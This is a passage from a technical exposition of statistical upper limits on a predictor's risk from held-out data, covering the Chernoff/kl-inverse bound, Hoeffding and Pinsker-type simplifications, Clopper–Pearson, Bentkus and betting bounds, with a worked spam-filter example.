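Langford's tutorial is the usual source for applying the bound to held-out data. Its main result, the test set bound, inverts the exact binomial tail to get an upper limit on a classifier's error rate. The Chernoff version for binary losses follows as a corollary. Langford describes the procedure as a game in which a learner chooses a classifier and gives it to a verifier, who only then draws the test examples and computes the upper limit.

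Langford proposed this as a replacement for a common shortcut, which treats the error rate as normally distributed and reports the average plus or minus two estimated standard deviations. If a classifier makes no mistakes on the test set, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the shortcut's interval contains only 0, however small the test set. Langford trained decision trees on several standard datasets and found that the shortcut also produced intervals extending below 0 or above 1. Every limit based on kl⁻¹ lies between X̄ and 1.

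Researchers still use the bound in this way. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) applies the Chernoff and binomial bounds to a held-out test set to obtain guarantees for conventionally trained networks. These guarantees are the baseline for networks whose guarantees come from their training data.

Kumar and Kargaran (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction*, compute an upper limit on the risk of one fitted predictor and a lower limit on the best risk that any predictor in a given class could achieve. If the upper limit meets a required accuracy, the fitted predictor is good enough. If the lower limit is too high to meet that requirement, there is no point in fitting more predictors from that class.

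Kumar and Kargaran decide which limits to report, and how much of the error probability to assign to each, before they look at the test data. A company that computes both limits at level δ and then publishes whichever looks more interesting can only guarantee an error probability of at most 2δ. It can use ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ) only if it decides in advance to report the upper limit.

### Computing the upper limit

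No formula in elementary functions gives kl⁻¹ for general q, but a computer can find it by bisection. The method keeps an interval that contains the answer and repeatedly halves it:

```
upper_inverse(q, c):
    low = q
    high = 1
    while high − low > 0.000000001:
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        if kl(q, mid) > c:
            high = mid
        else:
            low = mid
    return high
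```

If kl(q, mid) is larger than c, mid is too high and becomes the new upper end of the interval. Otherwise it becomes the new lower end. The function returns the upper end so that numerical error can only make the limit slightly too large, and the guarantee still holds.

*Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) describes the same method with the same tolerance and a maximum of 1,000 steps. The method never reaches that maximum at this tolerance, because 30 halvings shrink any interval inside [0,1] to a length of less than a billionth. The paper's formula for the midpoint has a minus sign where there should be a plus.

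For the improved spam filter, q = 0.02 and c = ln(20)/1000 ≈ 0.0029957. The first midpoint, halfway between 0.02 and 1, is 0.51. There kl is about 0.61, far above c, so 0.51 becomes the new upper end. The next five midpoints are also too high: 0.265, 0.1425, 0.0813, 0.0506 and 0.0353. The seventh, 0.0277, is too low, as is the eighth, 0.0315. After nine steps the answer lies between 0.0315 and 0.0334, and the method eventually settles at 0.03281. To check this by hand, take p = 0.0328:

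kl(0.02, 0.0328) = 0.02 ln(0.02/0.0328) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.9672) ≈ −0.00989 + 0.01288 = 0.00299,

which is just below c.

At δ = 0.05, the company can therefore state an upper limit of 3.28% on the filter's risk. Hoeffding's inequality would give 5.87% for the same data, and the Clopper–Pearson bound about 2.89%.

Lattimore and Szepesvari suggest Newton's method as an alternative. It replaces the curve with its tangent at the current guess p and moves to the point where the tangent reaches c:

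new p = p − (kl(q, p) − c) × p(1 − p)/(p − q).

Because kl(q, p) is convex in p, the tangent never lies above the curve, so each new guess is at or above the true upper inverse. Stopping after any number of steps therefore gives a valid upper bound. Starting from Hoeffding's bound of 0.0587, the first three steps give 0.0373, 0.0332 and 0.0328.

### When every loss is zero

If X̄ = 0, the upper inverse does have a simple formula. The condition kl(0, p) ≤ c becomes −ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, and the largest p that satisfies it is

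p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.00299, or about 0.0030.

This case also has a proof without exponentials or relative entropy. A loss never exceeds 1, so its expectation p is at most the probability that it is above zero. The probability of a zero loss is therefore at most 1 − p, and n independent losses are all zero with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is larger than 1 − δ^(1/n), this probability is less than δ. For coins, the exact binomial calculation gives the same limit, because the tail bound is exact at q = 0.

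Langford gives the slightly larger value ln(1/δ)/n, which follows from −ln(1 − p) ≥ p. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators require it for adverse events that did not occur in clinical trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided there were more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, the rule gives 0.100 and the exact formula gives 0.095, so the rule is slightly conservative.

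The rule of three gives an upper limit, not an estimate. If a side effect did not occur in any of 300 patients, the limit is 1 in 100, but the true frequency could be 1 in a million. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make side effects look more common than they are when companies use it to assign frequencies to effects that doctors reported only after a drug went on sale.

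The rule of three only works for δ = 0.05. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) recommend the exact formula because it allows other choices of δ, and use it to plan small trials. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at the initial dose. With δ = 0.10, a trial needs seven patients, all without hearing loss, to show that an additional treatment brings this rate below 31%. The upper limit is 28% with seven patients and would be 32% with six. If δ were 0.05, the trial would need nine patients.

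### How much data a given limit requires

The table shows the Chernoff upper limit for several sample sizes, empirical risks and error probabilities.

| n | X̄ | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.0295 | 0.0450 | 0.0667 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.0747 | 0.0941 | 0.1194 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.1888 | 0.2144 | 0.2457 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0046 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0328 | 0.0365 | 0.0411 |
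| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.1248 | 0.1312 | 0.1389 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.0236 | 0.0245 | 0.0257 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.1075 | 0.1093 | 0.1115 |

A much smaller error probability δ raises the upper limit fairly little, because the limit depends on δ only through its logarithm. For the improved filter, going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.001 divides the error probability by fifty and raises the upper limit from 0.0328 to 0.0411. The effect of more data depends on the empirical risk. Ten times as much data shrinks the gap between the upper limit and X̄ by a factor of 10 when there are no losses, but only by a factor of 3.3 to 3.6 when X̄ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

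To plan a test, fix a target risk p₀ and solve for n. An empirical risk X̄ below p₀ gives an upper limit of at most p₀ when

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/kl(X̄, p₀).

For X̄ = 0 the denominator is −ln(1 − p₀). With p₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 2.996/0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so the company needs 299 held-out points with no losses. At δ = 0.01 it needs 459, and at δ = 0.001 it needs 688.

The test needs many more points if the filter makes a few mistakes. With a single mistake, the Chernoff bound requires 573 points to certify a risk of 0.01 at δ = 0.05. At an empirical risk of 0.005 it requires about 1,940 points, and at 0.008 about 13,800. A filter that meets the target can also easily fail the smallest test, which allows no mistakes on 299 messages. A filter with a true risk of 0.005, half the target, passes only 22% of the time, and one with a risk of 0.001 passes 74% of the time.

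The company has to choose the sample size before it sees any results. Suppose it instead plans to test 299 messages and accept the filter if there are no mistakes. If there is exactly one mistake, it will continue testing to a total of 573 messages and accept the filter if there are no further mistakes. A filter with a true risk of just over 0.01 has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first stage and a 1.0% chance of passing at the second. Its total chance of passing is about 5.9%, which exceeds the 5% limit even though each stage meets it on its own.

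## Simpler formulas and what they give away

The Chernoff risk bound is easy to compute, but it is hard to see from kl⁻¹ how the limit depends on n, X̄ and δ. Textbooks therefore often replace kl(q, p) with a smaller expression that we can solve for p by hand. A smaller expression allows at least as many candidate risks, so the resulting limit is at least as large as the exact one, which keeps it valid but makes it looser.

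As before, let c = ln(1/δ)/n. All the limits below hold whenever the true risk is at most kl⁻¹(X̄ | c), so a company can compute several and report the smallest without changing δ.

### Two lower bounds on relative entropy

For fixed q, the derivative of kl(q, p) with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), and kl is zero at p = q. For q < p, integrating from q to p gives

kl(q, p) = ∫ (x − q) × 1/(x(1 − x)) dx, with x running from q to p.

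The factor 1/(x(1 − x)) is the curvature of the relative entropy at x and equals one over the variance of a coin flip with bias x. If we replace it with a constant lower bound, the integral becomes that constant times (p − q)²/2.

The product x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, so the curvature is at least 4. This gives Pinsker's inequality for coins:

kl(q, p) ≥ 2(p − q)².

The same argument works for p below q, so the inequality holds for every pair of biases.

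For small risks there is a better constant. Every x in the integral is at most p, and 1 − x is at most 1, so the curvature is at least 1/p. Therefore

kl(q, p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for q ≤ p.

Seldin calls this the refined Pinsker inequality and cites work by Marton and Samson from 1996 to 2000. It is stronger than Pinsker's inequality when p is below 1/4. At p = 0.04, the coefficient of (p − q)² is 12.5 instead of 2.

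The condition q ≤ p is essential. If q = 1, the divergence is only ln(1/p), so for small p no inequality that holds for both q ≤ p and q > p can have a factor near 1/(2p). *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019) uses one-sided inequalities for the same reason. An upper limit on the risk only needs the case q ≤ p, so the restriction loses nothing. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives a two-sided refinement by Ordentlich and Weinberger, which implies that the factor 2 can be replaced by ln(1/p) when that is larger. For the improved spam filter, with 20 mistakes on 1,000 messages and δ = 0.05, this refinement gives an upper limit of 0.0518 on the risk.

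### Hoeffding's inequality

Substituting Pinsker's inequality into the two Chernoff tail bounds gives Hoeffding's inequality. For every t > 0,

P(X̄ ≥ p + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²) and P(X̄ ≤ p − t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

To get a limit on the risk, we solve 2(p − X̄)² ≤ c, which gives

p ≤ X̄ + √(c/2) = X̄ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For the improved filter, the square root is 0.0387, so the limit is 0.0587 instead of the exact 0.0328.

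Seldin also proves Hoeffding's inequality directly. For a loss X in [0,1] with mean p, the logarithm of E[exp(λ(X − p))] is at most λ²/8. The proof first replaces the loss with a coin flip, coded as 0 or 1, that has the same mean. The second derivative of the logarithm in λ is then the variance of a flip of another coin, which is at most 1/4. Markov's inequality gives the tail bound exp(n(λ²/8 − λt)), which is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). This λ doesn't depend on p, whereas the best λ for the Chernoff bound does. Hoeffding's inequality therefore uses the variance of a fair coin flip, 1/4, for every predictor's losses.

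The direct proof also covers losses with different ranges. If the i-th loss lies in an interval of length rᵢ, the bound becomes exp(−2n²t²/(r₁² + … + rₙ²)). Suppose half the losses lie in [0,1] and the other half in [0, 0.1]. The sum of squares is then 0.505n, so the exponent is almost twice as large in magnitude as it would be if every range were 1. *A new tail bound for the sum of bounded independent random variables* (Loper and Regier, 2025) gives a bound for such cases that requires solving a two-dimensional convex optimisation problem. In the paper's simulations, it is often much tighter than Hoeffding's.

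### A formula for small risks

The refined inequality leads to a quadratic. If (p − X̄)² ≤ 2pc, then p² − 2(X̄ + c)p + X̄² ≤ 0, and the larger root gives

p ≤ X̄ + c + √(2X̄c + c²).

The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so a simpler but slightly larger limit is

p ≤ X̄ + 2c + √(2X̄c).

For the improved filter, 2c is 0.0060 and √(2X̄c) is 0.0109, so the simpler limit is 0.0369. The exact root of the quadratic gives 0.0343. Both versions have been used in PAC-Bayes, a family of risk bounds for predictors drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on the data. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) attributes the simpler version to Tolstikhin and Seldin (2013) and the solution of the quadratic to Rivasplata and colleagues (2019).

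García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, improve both. Their first inequality follows from the integral above if we keep the factor 1 − x, which is at most 1 − q. The curvature is then at least 1/(p(1 − q)), so

kl(q, p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p(1 − q)).

The resulting limit is the root of the quadratic with (1 − X̄)c in place of c.

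Their second inequality is kl(q, p) ≥ p − √(2pq − q²) for q ≤ p. Both sides are zero at p = q, so we only need to compare their derivatives with respect to p. On the right, the derivative is 1 − q/√(2pq − q²). Since 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)², the square root is at most p, and the derivative is at most (p − q)/p. The derivative of kl is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is at least as large. Solving for p gives

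p ≤ X̄ + c + √(2X̄c),

which is the simpler formula with c in place of 2c.

The table compares the limits for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Upper limit on the risk | X̄ = 0 | X̄ = 0.02 | X̄ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kl⁻¹(X̄ ∣ c), exact | 0.0030 | 0.0328 | 0.5386 |
| X̄ + √(c/2), Hoeffding | 0.0387 | 0.0587 | 0.5387 |
| X̄ + 2c + √(2X̄c) | 0.0060 | 0.0369 | 0.5607 |
| X̄ + c + √(2X̄c + c²) | 0.0060 | 0.0343 | 0.5578 |
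| The same, with (1 − X̄)c for c | 0.0060 | 0.0342 | 0.5402 |
| X̄ + c + √(2X̄c) | 0.0030 | 0.0339 | 0.5577 |

At X̄ = 0.50, Hoeffding's limit is almost exact because the curvature stays between 4 and 4.03 from 0.50 to 0.54. The formulas for small risks are less accurate there because they drop the factor 1 − x, which is about one half. This makes their excess over X̄ too large by a factor of about √2. Keeping 1 − x removes most of the error.

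Which formula is better also depends on the sample size. García-Pérez and colleagues rightly object to describing X̄ + 2c + √(2X̄c) as simply better than Hoeffding's formula. At δ = 0.05, it is better on 1,000 points only if X̄ is below about 0.18, and on 100 points only if X̄ is below about 0.065. With fewer than 24 points, Hoeffding's limit is lower even for a predictor that makes no mistakes on them.

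### Why the excess shrinks at two rates

In Hoeffding's formula, the excess over X̄ is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which shrinks like 1/√n whatever the empirical risk, so halving the excess takes four times as much data. In the formula X̄ + 2c + √(2X̄c), the excess has one term that shrinks like 1/√n and another that shrinks like 1/n. When X̄ = 0, only the 1/n term remains. Seldin calls this a "fast convergence rate".

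The two terms are equal when X̄ = 2c, or when the total loss nX̄ is 2 ln(1/δ), which is about six mistakes at δ = 0.05. The fast rate therefore depends on the number of mistakes as well as the error rate. A filter with a risk of 0.001 makes about six mistakes on 6,000 messages. The 1/n term dominates on much smaller samples and the 1/√n term on much larger ones.

The curvature explains both rates. When p is close to q, kl(q, p) is approximately (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)). Setting this equal to c gives

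p − q ≈ √(2p(1 − p)c).

If q stays fixed above zero as n grows, p approaches q, and the right-hand side shrinks like 1/√n. If q = 0, the gap p − q is p, so for small p the equation becomes p ≈ √(2pc), which gives p ≈ 2c. The square root disappears because a smaller risk also means a smaller variance.

At q = 0, this approximation gives a limit of about 2c, but the exact limit is close to c, as in the rule of three. The approximation is too large because it uses the curvature at p for the whole interval, and the curvature is much larger near zero.

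Hoeffding's inequality misses the fast rate because it replaces the curvature with its minimum, 4. At a risk of 0.02 the curvature is 51. For large samples with X̄ = 0.02, Hoeffding's excess is therefore too large by a factor of √(51/4), or about 3.6, and removing the difference would take about 13 times as much data. Both factors are somewhat lower on smaller samples. Hoeffding's formula would need about 9,100 messages with the same empirical risk to match the exact limit for the improved filter on 1,000 messages.

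The difference is largest when there are no mistakes. Certifying a risk of at most 0.01 then takes 14,979 points with Hoeffding's formula and 299 with the exact one. For 10,000 points with no mistakes, Hoeffding's limit is 0.0122, about 41 times the exact limit.

The same curvature gives a fast rate for lower limits. If p is below X̄, the integral runs from p to X̄ and the curvature there is at least 1/X̄, so p ≥ X̄ − √(2X̄c). For the improved filter, the bound is 0.0091, compared with an exact one-sided lower limit of 0.0110.

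### Multiplicative Chernoff bounds

Computer scientists often measure a deviation as a fraction of the expectation. For instance, they ask how likely a filter is to make at most half the expected number of mistakes. We write this fraction as ε because δ already stands for the error probability.

For the lower tail, put q = (1 − ε)p into the refined inequality. The difference p − q is εp, so kl(q, p) is at least ε²p/2 and

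P(X̄ ≤ (1 − ε)p) ≤ exp(−ε²np/2) for 0 < ε < 1.

If we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for p, we get X̄ + c + √(2X̄c + c²) again.

For the upper tail, q = (1 + ε)p is larger than p, so we start from the definition of kl. The first term is (1 + ε)p ln(1 + ε). Since ln y ≤ y − 1 for every positive y, the second term is at least −(q − p) = −εp. Together,

kl((1 + ε)p, p) ≥ p[(1 + ε) ln(1 + ε) − ε].

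Gerbessiotis simplifies this with ln(1 + ε) ≥ 2ε/(2 + ε). The expression in square brackets is then at least ε²/(2 + ε), so

P(X̄ ≥ (1 + ε)p) ≤ exp(−ε²np/(2 + ε)) for ε > 0.

For ε up to 1, the denominator is at most 3, which gives the common textbook form exp(−ε²np/3). *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* contains a weaker version with 4 in place of 3.

Suppose a filter has a risk of 0.05, and we want to bound the probability of at least 75 mistakes on 1,000 messages. Here np = 50 and ε = 0.5.

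| Bound on the probability | Value |
|---|---|
| exp(−n kl(q, p)) | 0.0032 |
| exp(−ε²np/(2 + ε)) | 0.0067 |
| exp(−ε²np/3) | 0.0155 |
| exp(−ε²np/4) | 0.0439 |
| exp(−2nt²), Hoeffding | 0.287 |

Even the version with 4 is much smaller than Hoeffding's bound, because it accounts for the low risk. Zhang (2019), in the lecture notes *Concentration of measure (2)*, remarks that constants are secondary in learning theory, where the main interest is in rates. Constants matter more to a company that has to report a specific number.

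Multiplicative bounds are useful for planning because they depend on the data only through np, the expected number of mistakes. By the lower-tail bound, the probability of seeing half the expected mistakes or fewer is at most 5% when np is at least 8 ln 20, or about 24. This takes about 240 messages if the risk is 0.10 and about 24,000 if it is 0.001.

### Formulas linear in the empirical risk

Some calculations need a limit of the form aX̄ + b, with a slightly above 1 and b proportional to 1/n. To derive one, write the refined inequality as p ≤ X̄ + √(2pc). For any λ > 0, the square root is at most λp/2 + c/λ, because the arithmetic mean of λp and 2c/λ is at least their geometric mean. Collecting the terms in p gives

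p ≤ X̄/(1 − λ/2) + c/(λ(1 − λ/2)) for 0 < λ < 2.

With λ = 1 the bound is 2X̄ + 2c, which is 0.0460 for the improved filter. With λ = 0.42 it is about 1.27X̄ + 3.01c, or 0.0343. The best λ always gives the root of the quadratic, so no choice of λ gives a tighter bound than the refined inequality.

A sharper family comes from the expected exponential of a coin. The relative entropy kl(q, p) is at least λq − ln(1 − p + p exp(λ)) for every λ. Put λ = −μ with μ > 0, and use −ln(1 − y) ≥ y with y = p(1 − exp(−μ)). Then kl(q, p) is at least p(1 − exp(−μ)) − μq, and therefore

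p ≤ (μX̄ + c)/(1 − exp(−μ)).

With μ = 0.51, this bound is about 1.277X̄ + 2.50c. For the improved filter it gives 0.0330, which is closer to the exact 0.0328 than any closed formula in the earlier table. But a μ that works well for one empirical risk can give a loose bound for another. At X̄ = 0.50, μ = 0.51 gives 0.646, while μ = 0.10 gives 0.557.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, prove a two-parameter version that recovers the exact inverse at the best choice of parameters. The relative entropy is jointly convex in q and p, so the exact limit is a concave function of X̄ and c. Each of its tangent planes therefore lies on or above it and gives a linear bound. At the improved filter's values, the tangent plane has slope 1.26 in X̄ and 2.48 in c, so one more mistake in 1,000 messages raises the limit by about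 0.0013.

The company may choose μ, or λ in the simpler family, after seeing the data, because every linear bound holds on any sample where the exact limit holds. In the proof of the tail bound, however, λ must be fixed before the data are collected.

Linear formulas are useful when someone needs to average or minimise a limit. The expected value of X̄ is p, so a company that expects a risk of 0.02 can calculate when planning that its linear limit on 1,000 messages will average at most 0.0330. The exact limit is never above the linear one, so its average is also at most 0.0330.

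In PAC-Bayes, the learner chooses a distribution over predictors to minimise a bound on risk. In a linear bound, the empirical risk and the penalty for fitting the data are separate terms with fixed weights. *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound* (2016) uses this to alternate between updating the distribution and λ, and gives a condition under which the procedure reaches the global minimum. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls this linear bound extremely tight and convenient in practice.

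Gradient descent can minimise a bound that has no closed formula. García-Pérez and colleagues compute the derivatives of kl⁻¹ by implicit differentiation and use the exact inverse to train neural networks. A simpler formula is even less necessary for certifying a single fixed predictor, since bisection computes kl⁻¹ in only about 30 steps.

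## Tighter bounds from the exact binomial tail and the whole sample

The Chernoff risk bound is tighter than the simpler formulas, but it can be tightened further. For binary losses, a computer can evaluate the binomial tail exactly instead of bounding it by an exponential. For graded losses, a bound can use the individual values, which contain information that their average does not.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

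If the losses are independent coin flips with the same bias p, the number of mistakes has a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound, named after a 1934 paper by C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson, is the upper limit

U(k) = the largest p in [0,1] for which n flips of a coin with bias p give at most k heads with probability at least δ,

where k is the observed number of mistakes. This is the earlier test of every candidate risk, with the exact tail in place of exp(−n kl(q, p)), and it is also Langford's test set bound. The tail probability falls as p rises, so bisection finds the limit. For the improved spam filter, with 20 mistakes on 1,000 messages and δ = 0.05, it is 0.0289, compared with 0.0328 from the Chernoff bound.

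As before, the limit is too low only if the test rejects the true risk, which happens with probability below δ. No valid limit that rises with the number of mistakes can be lower. Suppose another such limit V(k) were below U(k) for some k. If the true risk p were strictly between them, a sample would have at most k mistakes with probability more than δ. Since V rises with the number of mistakes, it would be below p on all of those samples, and so would be too low with probability more than δ.

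### What the exponential loses

The Chernoff exponent n kl(q, p) is the right one, as the comparison of likelihoods showed, but the bound omits a factor that shrinks like a power of n. Stirling's formula for factorials gives the probability of exactly nq heads as about exp(−n kl(q, p))/√(2πnq(1 − q)). Going down from nq heads, each further probability is roughly r = q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)) times the one before, so the terms form a geometric series and

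P(X̄ ≤ q) ≈ exp(−n kl(q, p)) / [(1 − r)√(2πnq(1 − q))].

For q = 0.05, p = 0.10 and n = 1,000, the denominator is 9.1. The exact ratio of the Chernoff bound to the tail probability is 9.3.

This factor makes the risk limit higher than δ requires. If the improved filter's risk were equal to its Chernoff limit of 0.0328, the filter would make 20 or fewer mistakes on about 1% of samples, although δ allows 5%.

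For large samples and a fixed δ, we can measure how far each limit lies above X̄ in standard errors. A standard error is the standard deviation of X̄, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a coin. The Chernoff limit lies about √(2 ln(1/δ)) standard errors above X̄, and the Clopper–Pearson limit about z, where z is the normal quantile, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. The last column of the table gives the square of the ratio of these two distances, which is how many times as much data the Chernoff bound needs to put its limit the same distance above X̄.

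| δ | √(2 ln(1/δ)) | Normal quantile z | Data needed, relative to Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 1.64 | 2.2 times |
| 0.01 | 3.03 | 2.33 | 1.7 times |
| 0.001 | 3.72 | 3.09 | 1.4 times |
| 0.000001 | 5.26 | 4.75 | 1.2 times |

The gap closes as δ shrinks because the tail of the normal distribution is roughly exp(−z²/2)/(z√(2π)). The Chernoff bound keeps the exponential and drops the denominator, which matters less as the exponential gets smaller. The gap also narrows for the improved filter. At δ = 0.05, the Chernoff limit is 1.4 times as far above X̄ as the Clopper–Pearson limit. At δ = 0.001, the Chernoff limit is 0.0411 and the Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.0377, and the ratio falls to 1.2.

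### Corrections for graded losses

The Clopper–Pearson proof doesn't cover losses strictly between 0 and 1, because the probability that their average is extreme can exceed the exact binomial tail. Recovering the missing factor for all losses in [0,1] therefore took much longer.

Talagrand's 1995 correction multiplies Hoeffding's bounds by roughly the ratio of the normal tail to exp(−z²/2). The correction contains a universal constant with no stated value, so it is more useful in theory than for computing a limit.

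Bentkus's 2004 paper compares the tail directly with a binomial one. If s is a whole number, then for independent losses in [0,1] with average expectation p,

P(nX̄ ≤ s) ≤ e × P(at most s heads in n flips of a coin with bias p),

where e ≈ 2.718. If the total loss is not a whole number, rounding it up keeps the bound valid. The resulting limit is simply the Clopper–Pearson limit with δ/e in place of δ. If the total loss on 1,000 messages is 20, Bentkus's limit is 0.0315, whether the losses are binary or graded.

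Because of the constant e, this bound is better than Chernoff's only when the exact binomial probability is less than 1/e times the Chernoff bound. This holds for 50 mistakes on 1,000 points at a risk of 0.10, where the Chernoff bound is 9.3 times the exact probability. It does not hold for samples with no losses, where the Chernoff bound is exact. For each q, one can use the smaller of the two tail bounds without changing δ, because both hold for every distribution.

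### What the average leaves out

Suppose a weather forecaster has a loss of exactly 0.3 on each of 100 held-out days. The Chernoff limit at δ = 0.05 is 0.418, the same as for a classifier that makes 30 mistakes on 100 points, because the bound depends on the sample only through X̄ and n. It doesn't use the fact that the losses are constant, which suggests a much smaller uncertainty.

Bentkus's bound has the same limitation and gives 0.406. Any valid limit that depends only on X̄ and n, and rises with X̄, must be at least 0.384 here. Such a limit must also hold for binary losses, and 0.384 is the Clopper–Pearson limit for 30 mistakes on 100 points. Getting a lower limit requires using the individual losses.

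An empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance as well as the average. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published a common version in 2009. With V for the sample variance (with n − 1 in the denominator), it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

p ≤ X̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

On large samples the square root term dominates, and it is small when the losses vary little. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the variance. For the forecaster, V is zero, and the last term alone gives a limit of 0.387. For the improved spam filter, the bound is 0.0406, which is worse than Chernoff's because binary losses have the largest variance possible for their mean and the last term only loosens the bound.

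### The betting bound

A betting bound uses the whole sample without estimating the variance separately. To test whether the risk could be m, imagine a gambler who thinks it is lower. The gambler starts with a capital of 1, and each loss X_i multiplies the capital by

1 + γ(X_i − m), with −1/(1 − m) ≤ γ ≤ 0.

Because γ is negative, the capital grows whenever a loss is below m. The restriction on γ keeps the capital from becoming negative even if a loss equals 1. If the risk is m, each factor has expectation 1. For a fixed γ and independent losses, the final capital also has expectation 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. A final capital of 1/δ or more is therefore evidence that the risk is not m.

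The best γ depends on the data. The optimised betting statistic is the final capital of a gambler who could choose γ with hindsight:

W(m) = the largest value of ∏(1 + γ(X_i − m)) over −1/(1 − m) ≤ γ ≤ 0.

The betting limit is the m at which W(m) reaches 1/δ, and we reject every m at or above it. For m up to X̄, the best choice is γ = 0, so W(m) = 1. Above X̄, W(m) rises with m, so we can again find the limit by bisection.

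For the forecaster whose losses all equal 0.3, every factor is 1 + γ(0.3 − m). For m above 0.3, the largest allowed stake is best and makes each factor 0.7/(1 − m). Solving (0.7/(1 − m))¹⁰⁰ = 20 gives m = 1 − 0.7 × 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.321.

No valid limit could be lower on this sample. Suppose the forecaster's loss is 1 with probability r and 0.3 otherwise, so the risk is 0.3 + 0.7r. The probability of no loss of 1 in 100 days is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. At r = 0.0295 this probability is 5% and the risk is 0.321. If a bound gave a lower limit for a hundred losses of 0.3, it would fail more than 5% of the time for some slightly smaller r.

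### Betting is never worse than Chernoff

The chord inequality from the proof of the tail bound also shows that W(m) is never smaller than exp(n kl(X̄, m)) for m above X̄. Write a = 1 − γm and b = 1 + γ(1 − m), which are the factors for losses of 0 and 1. For a loss x in between, the factor is (1 − x)a + xb. If a and b are positive, we can put λ = ln(b/a), and the chord inequality gives

(1 − x)a + xb = a(1 − x + x exp(λ)) ≥ a exp(λx) = a^(1−x) b^x.

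Multiplying over the sample, the final capital is at least a^(n(1−X̄)) b^(nX̄). Now choose γ = (X̄ − m)/(m(1 − m)), which lies in the allowed range. Then a = (1 − X̄)/(1 − m) and b = X̄/m, and the capital is at least

[((1 − X̄)/(1 − m))^(1−X̄) × (X̄/m)^X̄]ⁿ = exp(n kl(X̄, m)).

W(m) is the maximum over γ, so it is at least as large. If X̄ = 0, all losses are zero and both quantities equal (1 − m)⁻ⁿ.

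The Chernoff risk bound rejects m when exp(n kl(X̄, m)) exceeds 1/δ. If the betting bound can use the same threshold, its limit is no higher than Chernoff's on any sample. For binary losses the two limits are equal, because the chord inequality is an equality at 0 and 1. Betting therefore tightens the bound when losses vary less than coin flips, but it doesn't remove the factor that separates the Chernoff bound from the exact binomial tail.

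The logarithm of W(m) is also n times the smallest relative entropy between the observed distribution of losses and any distribution on [0,1] with mean at least m. The Chernoff bound instead uses the relative entropy between two coins.

### Why hindsight costs nothing

Markov's inequality applies to a fixed γ, while W(m) uses the best γ for the observed losses. Earlier proofs accounted for this choice by using a higher threshold. In one of them, ln W(m) must reach ln(1/δ) + ½ ln(n + 1) + ln 2 before m is rejected. For 1,000 points and δ = 0.05, this threshold is 7.14 instead of 3.00, and the limit for the improved spam filter would be 0.0415, well above the Chernoff limit. The advantage of the higher threshold is that it holds at every sample size at once.

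Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003 that identically distributed data need no correction when n is fixed in advance, and proved it for samples of one or two points. Norbert Gaffke conjectured the same in 2005 for independent data that need not be identically distributed. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales*, proved both conjectures, so that

P(W(p) ≥ 1/δ) ≤ δ

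for the true risk p. Their proof bounds W(p) by a larger statistic and shows that even this one needs no correction.

Let Y_i = (1 − X_i)/(1 − p), which is non-negative and has expectation 1. Statisticians call a non-negative quantity with expectation at most 1 an e-value. With θ = −(1 − p)γ, the gambler's factors become 1 − θ + θY_i, and θ runs from 0 to 1. Let A_k be the average of the product of k of the Y_i, taken over all sets of k data points. Thus A₀ = 1, A₁ is the average of the Y_i, and A_n is the product of all of them. These averages are symmetric polynomials in the Y_i, which is why the method is called SymPol.

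If we select each data point independently with probability θ, the expected product of the selected Y_i is the gambler's capital, ∏(1 − θ + θY_i). Given that we select k points, every set of k is equally likely, so the expected product is A_k. The capital is therefore a weighted average of A₀, …, A_n and cannot exceed the largest of them for any θ, including the best one.

It remains to show that the largest A_k reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Go through A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, and stop at the first one that is at least 1/δ, or at A_n if none is. The step from A_k to A_{k+1} equals the average, over sets S of k points and points i outside S, of

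(product of the Y_j in S) × (Y_i − 1).

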